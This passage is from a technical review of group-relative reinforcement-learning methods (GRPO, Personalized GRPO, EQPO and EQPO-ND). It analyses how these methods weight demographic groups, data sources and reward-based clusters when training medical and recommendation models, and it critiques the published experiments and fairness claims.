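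*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a further distortion in the prompts that survive such a filter. If a prompt with a true pass rate of .05 is not silent, at least one of its ten rollouts is correct, so its estimated pass rate is at least .1. A correct rollout then gets an advantage of at most 3.00, whereas the true pass rate would give 4.36. Wrong answers to very easy prompts likewise get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues note that the bias in the baseline disappears if silent prompts are included in the average, so it comes from excluding them.

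### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO has a "question-level difficulty bias": dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy or very hard questions, where the rewards hardly vary. This well-known criticism seems to contradict the table of pass rates.

The two results use different comparisons. Without the division, the advantage is the reward minus the mean, and its average size is 2p(1 − p).

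| Pass rate | Average size with division | Average size without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| .5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| .1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 3.3 |

Prompts of medium difficulty have the largest advantages with or without the division. But the division increases the advantages of very easy and very hard prompts by a larger factor, so these prompts count for more than they would if training maximized the average pass rate.

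With large rollout sets, GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate, instead of the average of p. Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work. Raising a pass rate from .05 to .10, or from .90 to .95, increases this objective almost twice as much as raising one from .50 to .55.

Dai and colleagues make the same criticism of GRPO, arguing that low-variance prompts in clinical data tend to be easy cases from the majority. That may be true of their data, but dividing by the standard deviation equally favours prompts that the policy almost always gets wrong. Removing the division could therefore hurt a group with many such prompts.

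A simulation by Bay and Yearick suggests the same. They simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts for 150 steps with eight rollouts each, using starting pass rates from Big-Math. The quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average pass rate of .99 with the division and .88 without it. However, each prompt had its own single parameter, so training on one prompt could not help or hinder another, as it can in a real model.

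Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and called their version Dr. GRPO. In their experiments on mathematics questions, it kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. Because they also stopped dividing each response's loss by its length, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

Two other papers removed only the division by the standard deviation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), this raised scores by 0.06 on average across tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that keeping the division generally hurt final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Neither paper compared demographic groups, so the effect on fairness is still unknown.

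### Hidden biases in the objective

In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) look for ways GRPO and related algorithms depart from simply maximizing reward. "Group-based" here refers to sets of rollouts. They write ten algorithms as versions of one formula and derive three properties that these algorithms can share.

Standard GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which can bias how it trains the opening tokens of a response. Suppose all five rollouts for an X-ray begin with the same words, but two are right and three are wrong. The shared words can't explain the difference, and since the advantages add up to zero, their effects on the opening should cancel. But if the correct rollouts are 50 tokens long and the wrong ones 100, each opening token receives 2 × 1.22/50, or about +0.049, from the correct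 rollouts and −3 × 0.82/100, or about −0.024, from the wrong ones. Training therefore reinforces the opening merely because the correct responses were shorter. A group weight doesn't introduce this bias, because it multiplies all the rollouts for a prompt by the same number, but a weight above 1 enlarges the bias on that group's prompts.

AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. Doubling every reward doubles both the gradients and this estimate, so the update stays the same. This holds only when there is no KL penalty and a small constant in AdamW's formula is negligible. Standard GRPO already removes such rescaling when it divides by the standard deviation, so this property of AdamW matters more for algorithms without that division.

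Only the ratios between group weights matter if there is no KL penalty, so doubling every weight has no effect. If there is a penalty, doubling every weight makes it relatively weaker. A weighting method that doesn't rescale the weighted advantages can therefore change how far the policy moves from the reference model, as well as how training is divided between groups.

The last property is that the policy can overshoot the clipping limit. When a token reaches the limit, its advantage stops contributing to the gradient, but AdamW's momentum from earlier steps can still push the policy past it. This can happen only when the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts.

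Fontana and colleagues also show that the value of the GRPO loss is a poor measure of progress. At the first update on a batch, the reward part of the standard loss is exactly zero because the advantages cancel. To find which demographic group is doing worst, a developer should therefore compare average rewards rather than losses.

These results are mainly mathematical. The paper doesn't measure how much the biases affect accuracy, and it includes no demographic groups.

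### Personalized GRPO

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the baseline itself. Their method, Personalized GRPO, compares each reward with all the rewards that the same preference group has earned so far in training:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ_g)/σ_g,

where μ_g and σ_g are the running mean and standard deviation for group g. The groups can be known in advance or come from clustering users.

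The five X-ray rollouts have rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. If the group's running mean is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.4, so a correct rollout has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one has −2. If the running mean is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the advantages are +3 and −0.33. The advantages for one prompt no longer have to add up to zero, and they depend on whether the policy did better or worse than it usually does for that group.

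A prompt whose rollouts all fail now also contributes to the gradient. With a running mean of .5, each failed rollout gets an advantage of −1. The update makes all those responses less likely but provides no information about which response would be better. If the policy never finds a correct answer to the prompt, these updates average to zero.

Wang and colleagues motivate Personalized GRPO with three groups whose pass rates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They derive the average advantages given above (0.60, 1.00 and 0.60) and write that the method corrects the imbalance. Their formula does not correct it, because a group with a pass rate of p has a running mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which gives the same three averages.

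The method does recover the signal lost to small rollout sets. In the earlier example, the older patients' average advantage with ten rollouts would rise from 0.26 to 0.44, and their share of the total from 3.0% to 4.6%. The method also stops favouring very easy and very hard prompts within a group, since all of a group's prompts share one standard deviation. Between groups, dividing by σ_g weights each group by 1/σ_g, which gives the same weight, 3.3, to a group with a pass rate of 0.1 and a group with a pass rate of 0.9.

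The main experiment used MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about one million film ratings from 6,040 users. The model received a user's age range, gender, occupation and recent films, and predicted which of four films the user watched next. Wang and colleagues clustered the users into ten groups by those demographic details and trained Qwen3-8B with several methods, including Stratified GRPO, which computes the group statistics from the current batch only, and Variational Preference Learning, which infers hidden preferences for each user.

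| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The gain in accuracy over GRPO is statistically significant (p = .009). The gap narrowed by only 1.2 points, and the paper reports no test or confidence interval for that change. Elsewhere the paper gives different accuracies with four candidate films, 65.8% for Personalized GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

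Two further runs suggest that this change in the gap is within the noise. Wang and colleagues treated all users as a single cluster in one run and assigned them to the ten clusters at random in the other. These should be almost the same method, because the average reward in a random cluster is close to the overall average. Accuracy was similar, at 73.0% and 72.0%, but the gaps were 10.1 and 18.4 points. The single-cluster run also had a narrower gap than the run with ten real clusters. The gap was 8.5 points with five clusters, 6.9 with twenty and 26.9 with fifty.

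The evidence for better average performance is stronger. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points when the researchers used real clusters instead of a single cluster, and it fell steadily as they replaced more of the cluster labels with random ones.

On three text-generation tasks, the reward measured how closely the output matched a reference text. With Qwen3-8B, Personalized GRPO raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, from .608 to .627 on invented music reviews by seven personas, from .608 to .614 on Goodreads book reviews and from .434 to .465 on descriptions of the next song a user would play. Two language models compared the outputs of the two methods and preferred Personalized GRPO's in 67% to 75% of cases for the book reviews, but in only 50% to 56% for the song descriptions. The clusters for the book reviews were star ratings, so the book-review results provide little evidence about groups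 of people.

Personalized GRPO doesn't adjust for how many prompts each group has. A group with 10% of the prompts still supplies 10% of the rollouts, however far its rewards lag behind. EQPO's weights address this.

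## Weighting groups by size and average reward

EQPO rescales GRPO's advantages to give more weight to small groups and to groups with low average rewards, and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. Dai and colleagues report that computing the advantages still takes less than 0.1% of the training time.

### The algorithm

Each training step uses a batch of prompts, 512 in the published experiments, with ten rollouts per prompt. Every prompt has a data source, meaning the dataset it comes from, and a group, such as patients over 75. (Where demographic labels are missing, EQPO-ND uses clusters of prompts instead.) The calculation has four steps:

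1. Compute the ordinary GRPO advantage of each rollout within its rollout set.
2. For each data source, count its prompts in the batch, N, and average their rewards, r̄. The source's *temperature* is √N × r̄. Do the same for each group within the source.
3. Divide each advantage by the source's temperature times the group's temperature. If that product is below a tiny constant, divide by the constant instead.
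4. Divide all the results by their standard deviation across the batch.

A group's weight is one divided by the product of the two temperatures. "Temperature" here means a divisor, not the setting that controls how randomly a model samples. The program recalculates the weight for every batch, so a group's weight falls as its average reward rises.

Because of the last step, doubling every weight has no effect, even with a KL penalty.

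### An example with two groups

Suppose a batch contains 400 prompts from group A, with a mean reward of 0.8, and 100 from group B, with a mean reward of 0.4. Both groups come from the same dataset, so they share the source's temperature, which cancels out in the last step.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 400 | 100 |
| Mean reward | .8 | .4 |
| Group temperature | √400 × .8 = 16 | √100 × .4 = 4 |
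| Factor applied to advantages after step 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of the update, GRPO | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the update, EQPO | 50% | 50% |

Group B's weight is four times group A's because B's smaller size and lower mean reward each contribute a factor of two. The weighting changes a correct rollout's GRPO advantage from +1.22 to +0.61 if the patient belongs to A, or to +2.45 if the patient belongs to B.

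The shares in the table assume that advantages have the same average size in both groups, but that size depends on the pass rate. If the pass rate is 0.8 for every prompt in A and 0.4 for every prompt in B, the average sizes are 0.80 and 0.98 with large rollout sets. B's share then rises from 23% to 55%.

Within a dataset, a group's contribution to the update is proportional to N under GRPO and to √N/r̄ under EQPO. The gradient of log J is the gradient of J divided by J, so dividing by the mean reward makes EQPO roughly maximize the sum of √N × log J over the groups, where J is a group's average reward. (This ignores the division by the standard deviation in step 1.) Raising a group's average from .2 to .4 counts as much in this sum as raising an equally large group's from .4 to .8. EQPO therefore favours groups with lower average rewards, but it doesn't put all the weight on the lowest one.

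Between datasets, the correction for size is stronger than the square root alone would make it. If a dataset contains only one group, its two temperatures are equal, and each of its N prompts gets a weight of 1/(N × r̄²). The prompts therefore contribute a total of 1/r̄², whatever N is.

The weighting matters because the datasets in the EQPO experiments differ greatly in size. CheXpert has 212,243 of the roughly 267,000 training records, and COVID-BLUES, a set of lung ultrasound videos, has 266. If batches reflect these proportions, a batch has about 407 prompts from CheXpert and usually none or one from COVID-BLUES. With equal mean rewards and one group per dataset, a single COVID-BLUES prompt carries as much weight as all 407 CheXpert prompts. Splitting CheXpert into four equal age groups only doubles its total weight.

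### From data sources to people

The formula comes from a method that weighted kinds of medical data instead of people. In *QoQ-Med*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a clinical model on 2.61 million question–answer pairs from nine domains, including chest X-rays, mammograms and electrocardiograms. They worried that common domains would dominate training. Their algorithm, Domain-aware Relative Policy Optimization (DRPO), already used a temperature of √N × r̄, both for each domain and for clusters of questions with similar rewards within it. The researchers had removed gender and race from the data, so they couldn't have weighted patients by either.

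DRPO also includes a safeguard that EQPO's formula lacks. It multiplies each scaled advantage s by

m = t / (t + max(s × k, 0)),

where k measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on that question, and t is the 90th percentile of s × k in the mini-batch. The factor halves a positive advantage at the 90th percentile and shrinks larger ones further, so that m × s can never exceed t/k. Dai, Chen and colleagues added it because the two temperatures can increase the variance of the advantages until outliers dominate the updates.

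DRPO averaged an F1 of .286 across eight kinds of medical image, compared with .200 for GRPO and .234 for Proximal Policy Optimization. It averaged .259 with domain weights alone and .283 with both levels of weights but no safeguard. Compared with GRPO, DRPO raised F1 from .058 to .253 on mammograms but lowered it from .404 to .303 on pathology slides. DRPO also did better than GRPO when the researchers gave every dataset the same share of the training data, so its advantage can't come only from correcting for differences in dataset size. None of these results compares performance between groups of people.

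FairGRPO, published in October 2025, replaced the clusters of questions with demographic groups. There is no sign that the algorithm changed in EQPO, the later version of the paper. The results for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B are the same in both versions, apart from rounding. EQPO added a third model (QoQ-Med3-8B), ablations (experiments that remove or alter one component at a time), and a theoretical argument that the first version had left to future work.

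The headline figures also changed between versions. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 workshop version, *FairGRPO*, reports that the standard deviation of F1 across groups fell by up to 28.9% compared with GRPO. In the paper's table, however, 28.9% is the reduction in the F1 gap on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B compared with the best baseline, and the standard deviation fell by about half compared with GRPO. EQPO's headline reduction of 43.9% is for a different model, QoQ-Med3-8B, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how much the method improved.

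### The convergence argument

Dai and colleagues argue in two stages that EQPO should narrow gaps between groups. In the first, they assume no KL penalty and the same starting accuracy for all groups. Under GRPO, the majority's larger share of the prompts gives it a larger share of the gradient, so the policy improves more on the majority's prompts and a gap opens. Dividing by the temperature increases the minority's contribution and slows the growth of the gap.

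The second stage adds the KL penalty. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the penalty pulls it back more strongly, until this pull balances the pull of the reward and training settles. Up to that point, the argument takes each group's total improvement to be

gain in accuracy ≈ C × (group weight) × N × (average size of the advantage),

where C is the same for every group and both methods. With equal mean rewards, the minority's share of the total gain is

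- N₁/(N₁ + N₂) under GRPO, and
- √N₁/(√N₁ + √N₂) under EQPO,

where N₁ is the size of the minority and N₂ that of the majority. If the majority is 100 times larger, these shares are 1/101 and 1/11, or about 1.0% and 9.1%. The minority's share is therefore about 9.2 times larger under EQPO. Dai and colleagues add that later updates can't reverse this, because the policy has used up the distance from the reference model that the penalty allows.

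Even if all of this is right, most of the gap remains. Suppose the two groups' gains add up to 11 percentage points. Under GRPO the majority gains 10.9 points and the minority 0.1, and under EQPO they gain 10 and 1, so the gap widens by 9 points instead of 10.8. As the majority pulls ahead, the mean rewards shift more weight to the minority, but not by much. With mean rewards of .8 for the majority and .4 for the minority, the minority's share of the update is only a sixth. To contribute as much as the majority, the minority would need a mean reward a tenth of the majority's.

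### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of equal starting accuracy excludes groups that are already behind, which are the main reason to use such a method. EQPO should do better for these groups than the argument suggests, because a low mean reward increases a group's weight. But it can do harm when a small group is already ahead. In the glaucoma study, Hispanic patients were the smallest ethnic group and the best served. By the test-set figures, √N times accuracy is 4.9 for them and 22.8 for non-Hispanic patients, so EQPO's formula would give each Hispanic patient about 4.6 times as much weight as each non-Hispanic patient.

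The argument also assumes that training on one group doesn't systematically help or hurt another. This is doubtful for X-rays, since a policy that learns to recognise pneumonia in younger patients will probably recognise it better in older ones too. Suppose each group also gets 80% of the benefit of training on the other. With the same 100-to-1 imbalance, the minority's gain would be .01 + .8 × .99 = .80 under GRPO and .09 + .8 × .91 = .82 under EQPO, in units of the total direct gain. The minority's gain would then be about 2% larger under EQPO, rather than nine times as large. If the two groups instead need conflicting changes to the policy, the weights determine which group benefits, and giving the minority more weight may lower the majority's accuracy.

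Evidence from mixtures of tasks suggests that a group's accuracy gains are not proportional to its share of the gradient. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained three models with GRPO on several tasks, sampling each task equally often. In one mixture, the squared gradients for simple arithmetic were up to 33 times as large as those for harder mathematics, yet arithmetic showed the smallest gains after the first half of training. Sampling tasks more often if they had larger gradients lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons.

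Wu and colleagues also found that advantage size correlated with gradient size within a task but not between tasks. A group that accounts for half of the total advantage may therefore account for much more or less than half of the gradient. Cases of the same disease in patients of different ages are more alike than programming and arithmetic tasks. The mismatch may therefore be smaller for demographic groups, but nobody seems to have measured it.

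In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the training data came from each of four domains: mathematics, film reviews, factual questions and reasoning questions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts. With equal shares, training raised the average score over five tests by 3.9 points. Tripling a domain's share from 25% to 75% raised accuracy on its own tests by only another 0.6 to 1.7 points. If gains were proportional to shares, these additional gains would have averaged about 8 points.

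The second stage of the argument depends on the KL penalty, which Dai and colleagues switched off in all their experiments. Without it, there is no point at which the reward and the penalty balance, so the claim that early gains are preserved doesn't apply to any published EQPO result. The claim is also questionable when the penalty is on, because the penalty depends on the policy's current distance from the reference model, not on the updates that led there. Later updates can therefore undo a gain for the minority and improve the majority's results instead, without increasing that distance.

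EQPO shifts some of the training towards smaller groups, which should help them if they need the model to learn something it doesn't learn from the majority's data.

### When the mean reward is close to zero

A group on which the policy almost always fails gets a very large weight. If B's mean reward in the example is .04 instead of .4, its temperature is 0.4 and its weight is 40 times A's. Suppose the pass rate is .04 for every prompt in B and .8 for every prompt in A, with ten rollouts per prompt. About two thirds of B's prompts are then silent, but B still supplies about 75% of the update, nearly all of it from some 34 prompts. About 28 of those have exactly one correct rollout, and they account for more than half of the update, though there are 500 prompts in total.

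Rescaling by the batch's standard deviation doesn't prevent this. It keeps the advantages from growing without limit, but it shrinks every group's advantages, so A's prompts barely affect the update. Clipping doesn't prevent it either. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) note in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities but not the size of the advantage. At the first update on a batch the ratio is 1, so the whole advantage takes effect.

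Very small groups make the problem worse, because a few rollouts determine their mean reward. Suppose a batch contains one COVID-BLUES ultrasound prompt, and one of its ten rollouts is correct. Both temperatures are √1 × .1 = .1, so the prompt's weight is 100. In a group of 200 CheXpert X-ray prompts, from a dataset with 407, each prompt's weight is about .014 if all have a mean reward of .5. The COVID-BLUES prompt therefore counts about 7,000 times as much as each of these CheXpert prompts. If the next COVID-BLUES prompt has nine correct rollouts, its weight is only 1.2.

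Published weights from an EQPO-ND run are similarly uneven. In HAM10000, a set of skin images, one cluster had an average scaling factor of 2.113 and the other 0.001, a ratio of roughly 2,000 to 1. In a batch of 512 prompts, √N can differ by a factor of at most 23, so very low mean rewards must account for most of the ratio. Some of this may be harmless, because if every rollout in a cluster failed, the large factor only multiplied advantages of zero. The paper doesn't report how often that happened.

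*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes a similar problem with a rule that keeps raising the weight of the worst-performing task. That task's weight quickly rose towards one, leaving almost nothing for the other tasks. EQPO's weights don't accumulate from one training step to the next, but only the tiny constant in step 3 limits how large they can get. A developer could cap the weights, average the rewards over many batches, or restore the safeguard from DRPO. Dai and colleagues don't report testing any of these.

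The weights also depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, but it changes EQPO's temperatures. If every response in the example earned an extra .2 for correct formatting, the mean rewards would be 1.0 and .6, and B's weight would fall from 4 times A's to 3.3 times. Some implementations give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. On that scale, a group with 40% accuracy has a mean reward of −.2, and the formula no longer works. In a 50-step run, Dai and colleagues added a language model's score for reasoning quality to the reward, but they don't discuss this dependence.

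### Why a group's cases are hard

A group's mean reward measures how often the policy fails on that group, but not why. The policy may do badly because the group was rare in the original model's training data, or because the group's hospitals had worse equipment. Extra training on the group makes sense in the first case, but in the second, the images may lack the information needed for a diagnosis, and extra weight only adds noise.

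Wrong labels also lower the mean reward. If 20% of a group's labels are wrong, a model that diagnoses every case correctly earns a mean reward of .8 on that group, and EQPO gives the group 25% more weight than an equally large group with correct labels. On the mislabelled prompts, only rollouts that match the wrong label earn a reward. If few do, each one gets a large positive advantage, which the group weight increases further.

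Label quality varies in the data used for EQPO. In PAD-UFES-20, biopsies confirmed every skin cancer but only somewhat more than half of the other skin diseases. Younger patients have fewer skin cancers, so their labels may be less reliable on average. An age group's mean reward could therefore partly reflect how often doctors biopsied its patients.

Lucky guesses are another source of noise, because most of the datasets have only two or five possible labels. Wang, Basu and colleagues separate the probability of reasoning to the correct answer from the probability of guessing it. Suppose a policy works out the diagnosis in 10% of a group's rollouts and picks one of five labels at random in the rest. It is right 10% + 90%/5 = 28% of the time, and 64% of its correct answers are guesses. GRPO gives a correct guess the same advantage as a reasoned answer to the same prompt, and EQPO then scales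 that advantage up because the group's mean reward is low.

One alternative to GRPO gives every correct rollout the same advantage, however rare correct answers are, and adjusts the advantages of wrong rollouts so that the total is still zero. On four mathematics tests whose answers come from a small set, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 38.5% with GRPO to 43.1%. On four tests with open answers, accuracy barely changed (30.0% and 30.1%). These results fit the idea that large advantages for rare correct answers do harm when guessing is easy. The experiment had no demographic groups, and nobody seems to have combined this method with group weights.

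Mean rewards also differ between datasets for reasons unrelated to patients. Random guessing earns a mean reward of 0.5 on a two-label dataset and 0.2 on a five-label one. With those means, the source's temperature alone would give a five-label dataset 2.5 times as much weight as an equally large two-label one.

### Square-root and linear weights

Dai and colleagues tested whether the square root matters by training QoQ-Med3-8B with a temperature of N × r̄ instead of √N × r̄. In the two-group example, this linear version gives B eight times A's weight and 67% of the update. Within a dataset, a group's contribution no longer depends on its size.

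| Measure | GRPO, no weights | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.62% | 78.66% | 79.40% |
| F1 | .3008 | .3020 | .2716 |
| Accuracy gap | 10.05 | 9.28 | 8.03 |
| F1 gap | .0918 | .0526 | .0606 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 10.38 | 5.49 | 4.65 |
| False positive rate difference | 8.47 | 5.24 | 7.22 |
| Predictive parity gap | 16.63 | 22.66 | 29.59 |

(The gaps and differences are in percentage points, except for F1.)

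Dai and colleagues conclude that the square root offers the best trade-off between fairness and performance, but their table is less decisive. Of the eleven measures they report, the square root is best on five and linear weights on another five. The remaining measure, the predictive parity gap, is narrowest without weights.

The main evidence for the square root is F1, which is about 10% lower with linear weights. One would expect higher accuracy and lower F1 from a model that diagnoses rare diseases less often. Such a model could have a narrow equal opportunity difference because it misses those diseases in every group. It isn't possible to tell from the averages whether this happened. The ablation results also don't include the spread across training runs, so small differences, such as .0526 against .0606 for the F1 gap, may be noise.

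The paper's other objection to linear weights is that they differ by several orders of magnitude between groups and make training numerically unstable. This is plausible, particularly if both temperatures are linear. The total contribution of a single-group dataset would then be proportional to 1/N, so the smallest datasets would count the most. But square-root weights still produce factors of 2.113 and .001 in HAM10000, so they don't remove the problem.

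Zhou and colleagues compared three domain weights in their method, DISCO. DISCO multiplies the reward by the domain weight and by one divided by the prompt's pass rate. It omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cancel the weights. For a domain with a share p of the prompts, they tried log(1 + 1/p), its square, and 1/p. In their training sets, one domain had 75% of the prompts and each of the others had about 8.3%. At those shares, the logarithm gives a small domain 3 times the weight of the large one, as 1/√p would, and the other two formulas give it about 9 times the weight.

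| Average accuracy | Logarithm | Logarithm squared | 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.80% | 47.14% | 47.33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.91% | 64.79% | 64.83% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 27.94% | 24.92% | 25.58% |

The milder weights worked best for all three models, but the difference exceeded one percentage point only for LLaMA3.2-1B. This is modest independent support for using something like a square root when the groups are tasks, though not necessarily when they are people.

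DISCO's ablation also separates the effect of size from that of difficulty, which the published EQPO ablations do not. Compared with GRPO, weighting by domain size alone changed average accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points on these models. Weighting by both size and difficulty changed it by +1.6, −0.1 and +1.7 points. The largest gain for a small domain came with another model, Qwen3-0.6B, when factual questions made up 75% of the data. Accuracy on film reviews was 57.9% with GRPO and 82.6% with DISCO. But when mathematics was the large domain, DISCO scored 3.7 points lower than GRPO on one mathematics test and 1.7 points lower on the other.

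Another EQPO ablation kept the data-source temperature but removed the group temperature. The F1 gap was .0924, about the same as GRPO's .0918, and F1 fell to .2704. The equal opportunity difference still narrowed, from 10.38 to 6.56. In this experiment, the narrower F1 gap therefore depended on weighting groups within each dataset, which requires the algorithm to know or guess each patient's group.

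## Forming groups when demographic labels are missing

EQPO needs a group for every prompt, but many datasets don't include one. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, according to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025). *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of American lenders, who must treat groups fairly but, with few exceptions, may not ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex.

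Medical records are often incomplete. Five of the seven datasets in the EQPO experiments provide age and sex, and the other two provide only age. The experiments use no racial labels.

One workaround is to guess the missing labels from a proxy such as a postcode, or with a trained classifier. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) warns that this often introduces bias and legal problems. EQPO-ND instead forms groups without inferring anybody's age or sex.

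### Clustering prompts by their rewards

EQPO-ND represents each prompt by a list of its rollouts' rewards. With ten rollouts and right-or-wrong rewards, this is a vector of ten zeros and ones. The standard K-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

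The *elbow method* sets the number of clusters, k, by trying several values, up to ten by default, and picking the one beyond which extra clusters barely bring the vectors closer to their centres. The program does this separately for each data source in every batch. EQPO-ND then weights each cluster as EQPO weights a demographic group, so small clusters and clusters with low rewards count for more.

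*FairGRPO* gives two reasons for clustering cases by their rewards. Clustering a vector of ten rewards takes much less computation than clustering the long numerical description of an image that a neural network produces. The rewards also reflect how difficult a case is for the policy instead of what the image looks like. Common cases should then form large clusters with high rewards, and rare cases should form small clusters with low rewards.

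Dai, Chen and colleagues had used the same clustering in DRPO "to uncover patterns in question difficulty", but *FairGRPO* describes the clusters as "latent demographic groups". That description is accurate only if question difficulty correlates with demographics.

### What the reward vectors measure

The reward vectors are an odd way to represent difficulty, though this is an inference from the published algorithm and Dai and colleagues do not report it. The policy samples rollouts independently, so their order is arbitrary, but K-means compares the first reward of one prompt with the first reward of another. With five rollouts, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) both record one correct answer, yet the squared distance between them is 2, while the squared distance from either to (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is 1. A prompt with one correct answer can therefore be closer to a prompt with none than to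 another prompt with one.

For two prompts with pass rates p and q and n rollouts each, the expected squared distance is

n × (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)).

If p is 0.5, the average distance is n/2 for any q. A prompt that the policy solves half the time is therefore as far, on average, from similar prompts as from prompts that the policy always or never solves.

K-means can still separate easy prompts from hard ones if the difference is large, for example if half the prompts have a pass rate of .9 and the rest .1. It does badly when pass rates are similar. If every prompt had a pass rate of .5, the tightest split into two clusters would separate prompts by whether one particular rollout, such as the third, was correct. With ten rollouts, the clusters' mean rewards would be .55 and .45, and the second cluster would get 22% more weight by chance. Clustering prompts by their average reward would avoid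 this and lose nothing, since the order of right-or-wrong rewards is unrelated to the pass rate. The published ablations don't include that version.

Some data sources also have too few prompts in each batch to cluster. If batches reflect the sizes of the datasets, PAD-UFES-20 and a set of brain scans called Hemorrhage each supply only about four prompts per batch, which is too few for any algorithm to find age groups. COVID-BLUES is smaller and supplies even fewer.

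Even when the clustering works as intended, it produces different weights than demographic labels would. Suppose a dataset has equally many men and women, and for each sex, half the prompts have a pass rate of .9 and half have a pass rate of .1. Grouping by sex gives men and women the same weight, because both have a mean reward of .5. Clustering instead gives the hard prompts nine times the weight of the easy ones, regardless of the patient's sex.

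### How well the clusters match demographic groups

After training QoQ-Med3-8B without demographic labels, Dai and colleagues compared the clusters with the true labels. One of their measures, the *adjusted Rand index*, is based on how often the clusters and the labels agree on whether two prompts belong together, across all pairs of prompts. It is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. The clusters scored 0.109, so they mostly did not match the demographic groups.

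The other measure, *normalised mutual information*, was 0.355. It also runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much knowing a prompt's cluster reduces uncertainty about the patient's group, but it is not corrected for chance. For example, if five prompts from women and five from men are each placed in their own cluster, the clusters are useless, yet the usual formula gives 0.46. The adjusted Rand index gives 0, so it is the better guide here.

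The best evidence that the clusters match demographic groups comes from VinDr-Mammo, a mammogram dataset. In one of its two clusters, 33% of the patients were 76 or older, compared with 3% in the other. The first cluster had an average scaling factor of 0.936 and the second 0.001, so older patients were much more likely to be in the cluster with the larger scaling factor. But two thirds of the patients in that cluster were under 76. The older group may also be very small, since its published error rates are consistent with only 12 images in the test set.

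A cluster can contain many older patients even when the algorithm has not grouped patients by age. The policy described earlier, which answers "benign" for every skin image in ISIC-2020, is always right on benign images and always wrong on malignant ones, so K-means would split the dataset exactly by diagnosis. Malignant images were far more common among patients over 75 than in any younger group, so the malignant cluster would contain a much larger share of older patients than the benign one. The malignant cluster's large weight would not help these patients, because none of its prompts would produce a training signal.

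Those clusters would also be perfectly stable. Dai and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index. They took all the pairs of prompts that shared a cluster at either of two successive checkpoints and calculated the proportion that shared one at both. At the end of training, the index was 1.000 for six datasets and .860 for CheXpert. Prompts with middling pass rates should sometimes change clusters just because the policy generates new rollouts. A perfect score suggests that hardly any prompts were near a boundary, perhaps because the policy was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on each one. It could also mean that a dataset had only one cluster, and neither explanation involves demographics.

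### Comparison with random clusters

Dai and colleagues also trained QoQ-Med3-8B with random clusters. The first column below shows the run discussed earlier with weights for data sources only, and the last shows the earlier run with ordinary EQPO.

| Measure | No clusters | Random clusters | Reward-based clusters | Demographic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | .2704 | .2870 | .2944 | .3020 |
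| Accuracy | 77.78% | 78.18% | 79.20% | 78.66% |
| F1 gap | .0924 | .0810 | .0715 | .0526 |
| Accuracy gap | 10.82 | 9.89 | 7.85 | 9.28 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 6.56 | 6.33 | 5.70 | 5.49 |
| False positive rate difference | 5.45 | 5.99 | 5.78 | 5.24 |
| Predictive parity gap | 27.49 | 31.76 | 30.59 | 22.66 |

(The gaps and differences are in percentage points, except for F1.)

Reward-based clusters did better than random ones on every measure. The paper says they also beat having no clusters "on every fairness metric", but this is wrong for two of them. The predictive parity gap was 27.49 points without clusters and 30.59 with reward-based ones, and the false positive rate difference was 5.45 without clusters and 5.78 with reward-based ones.

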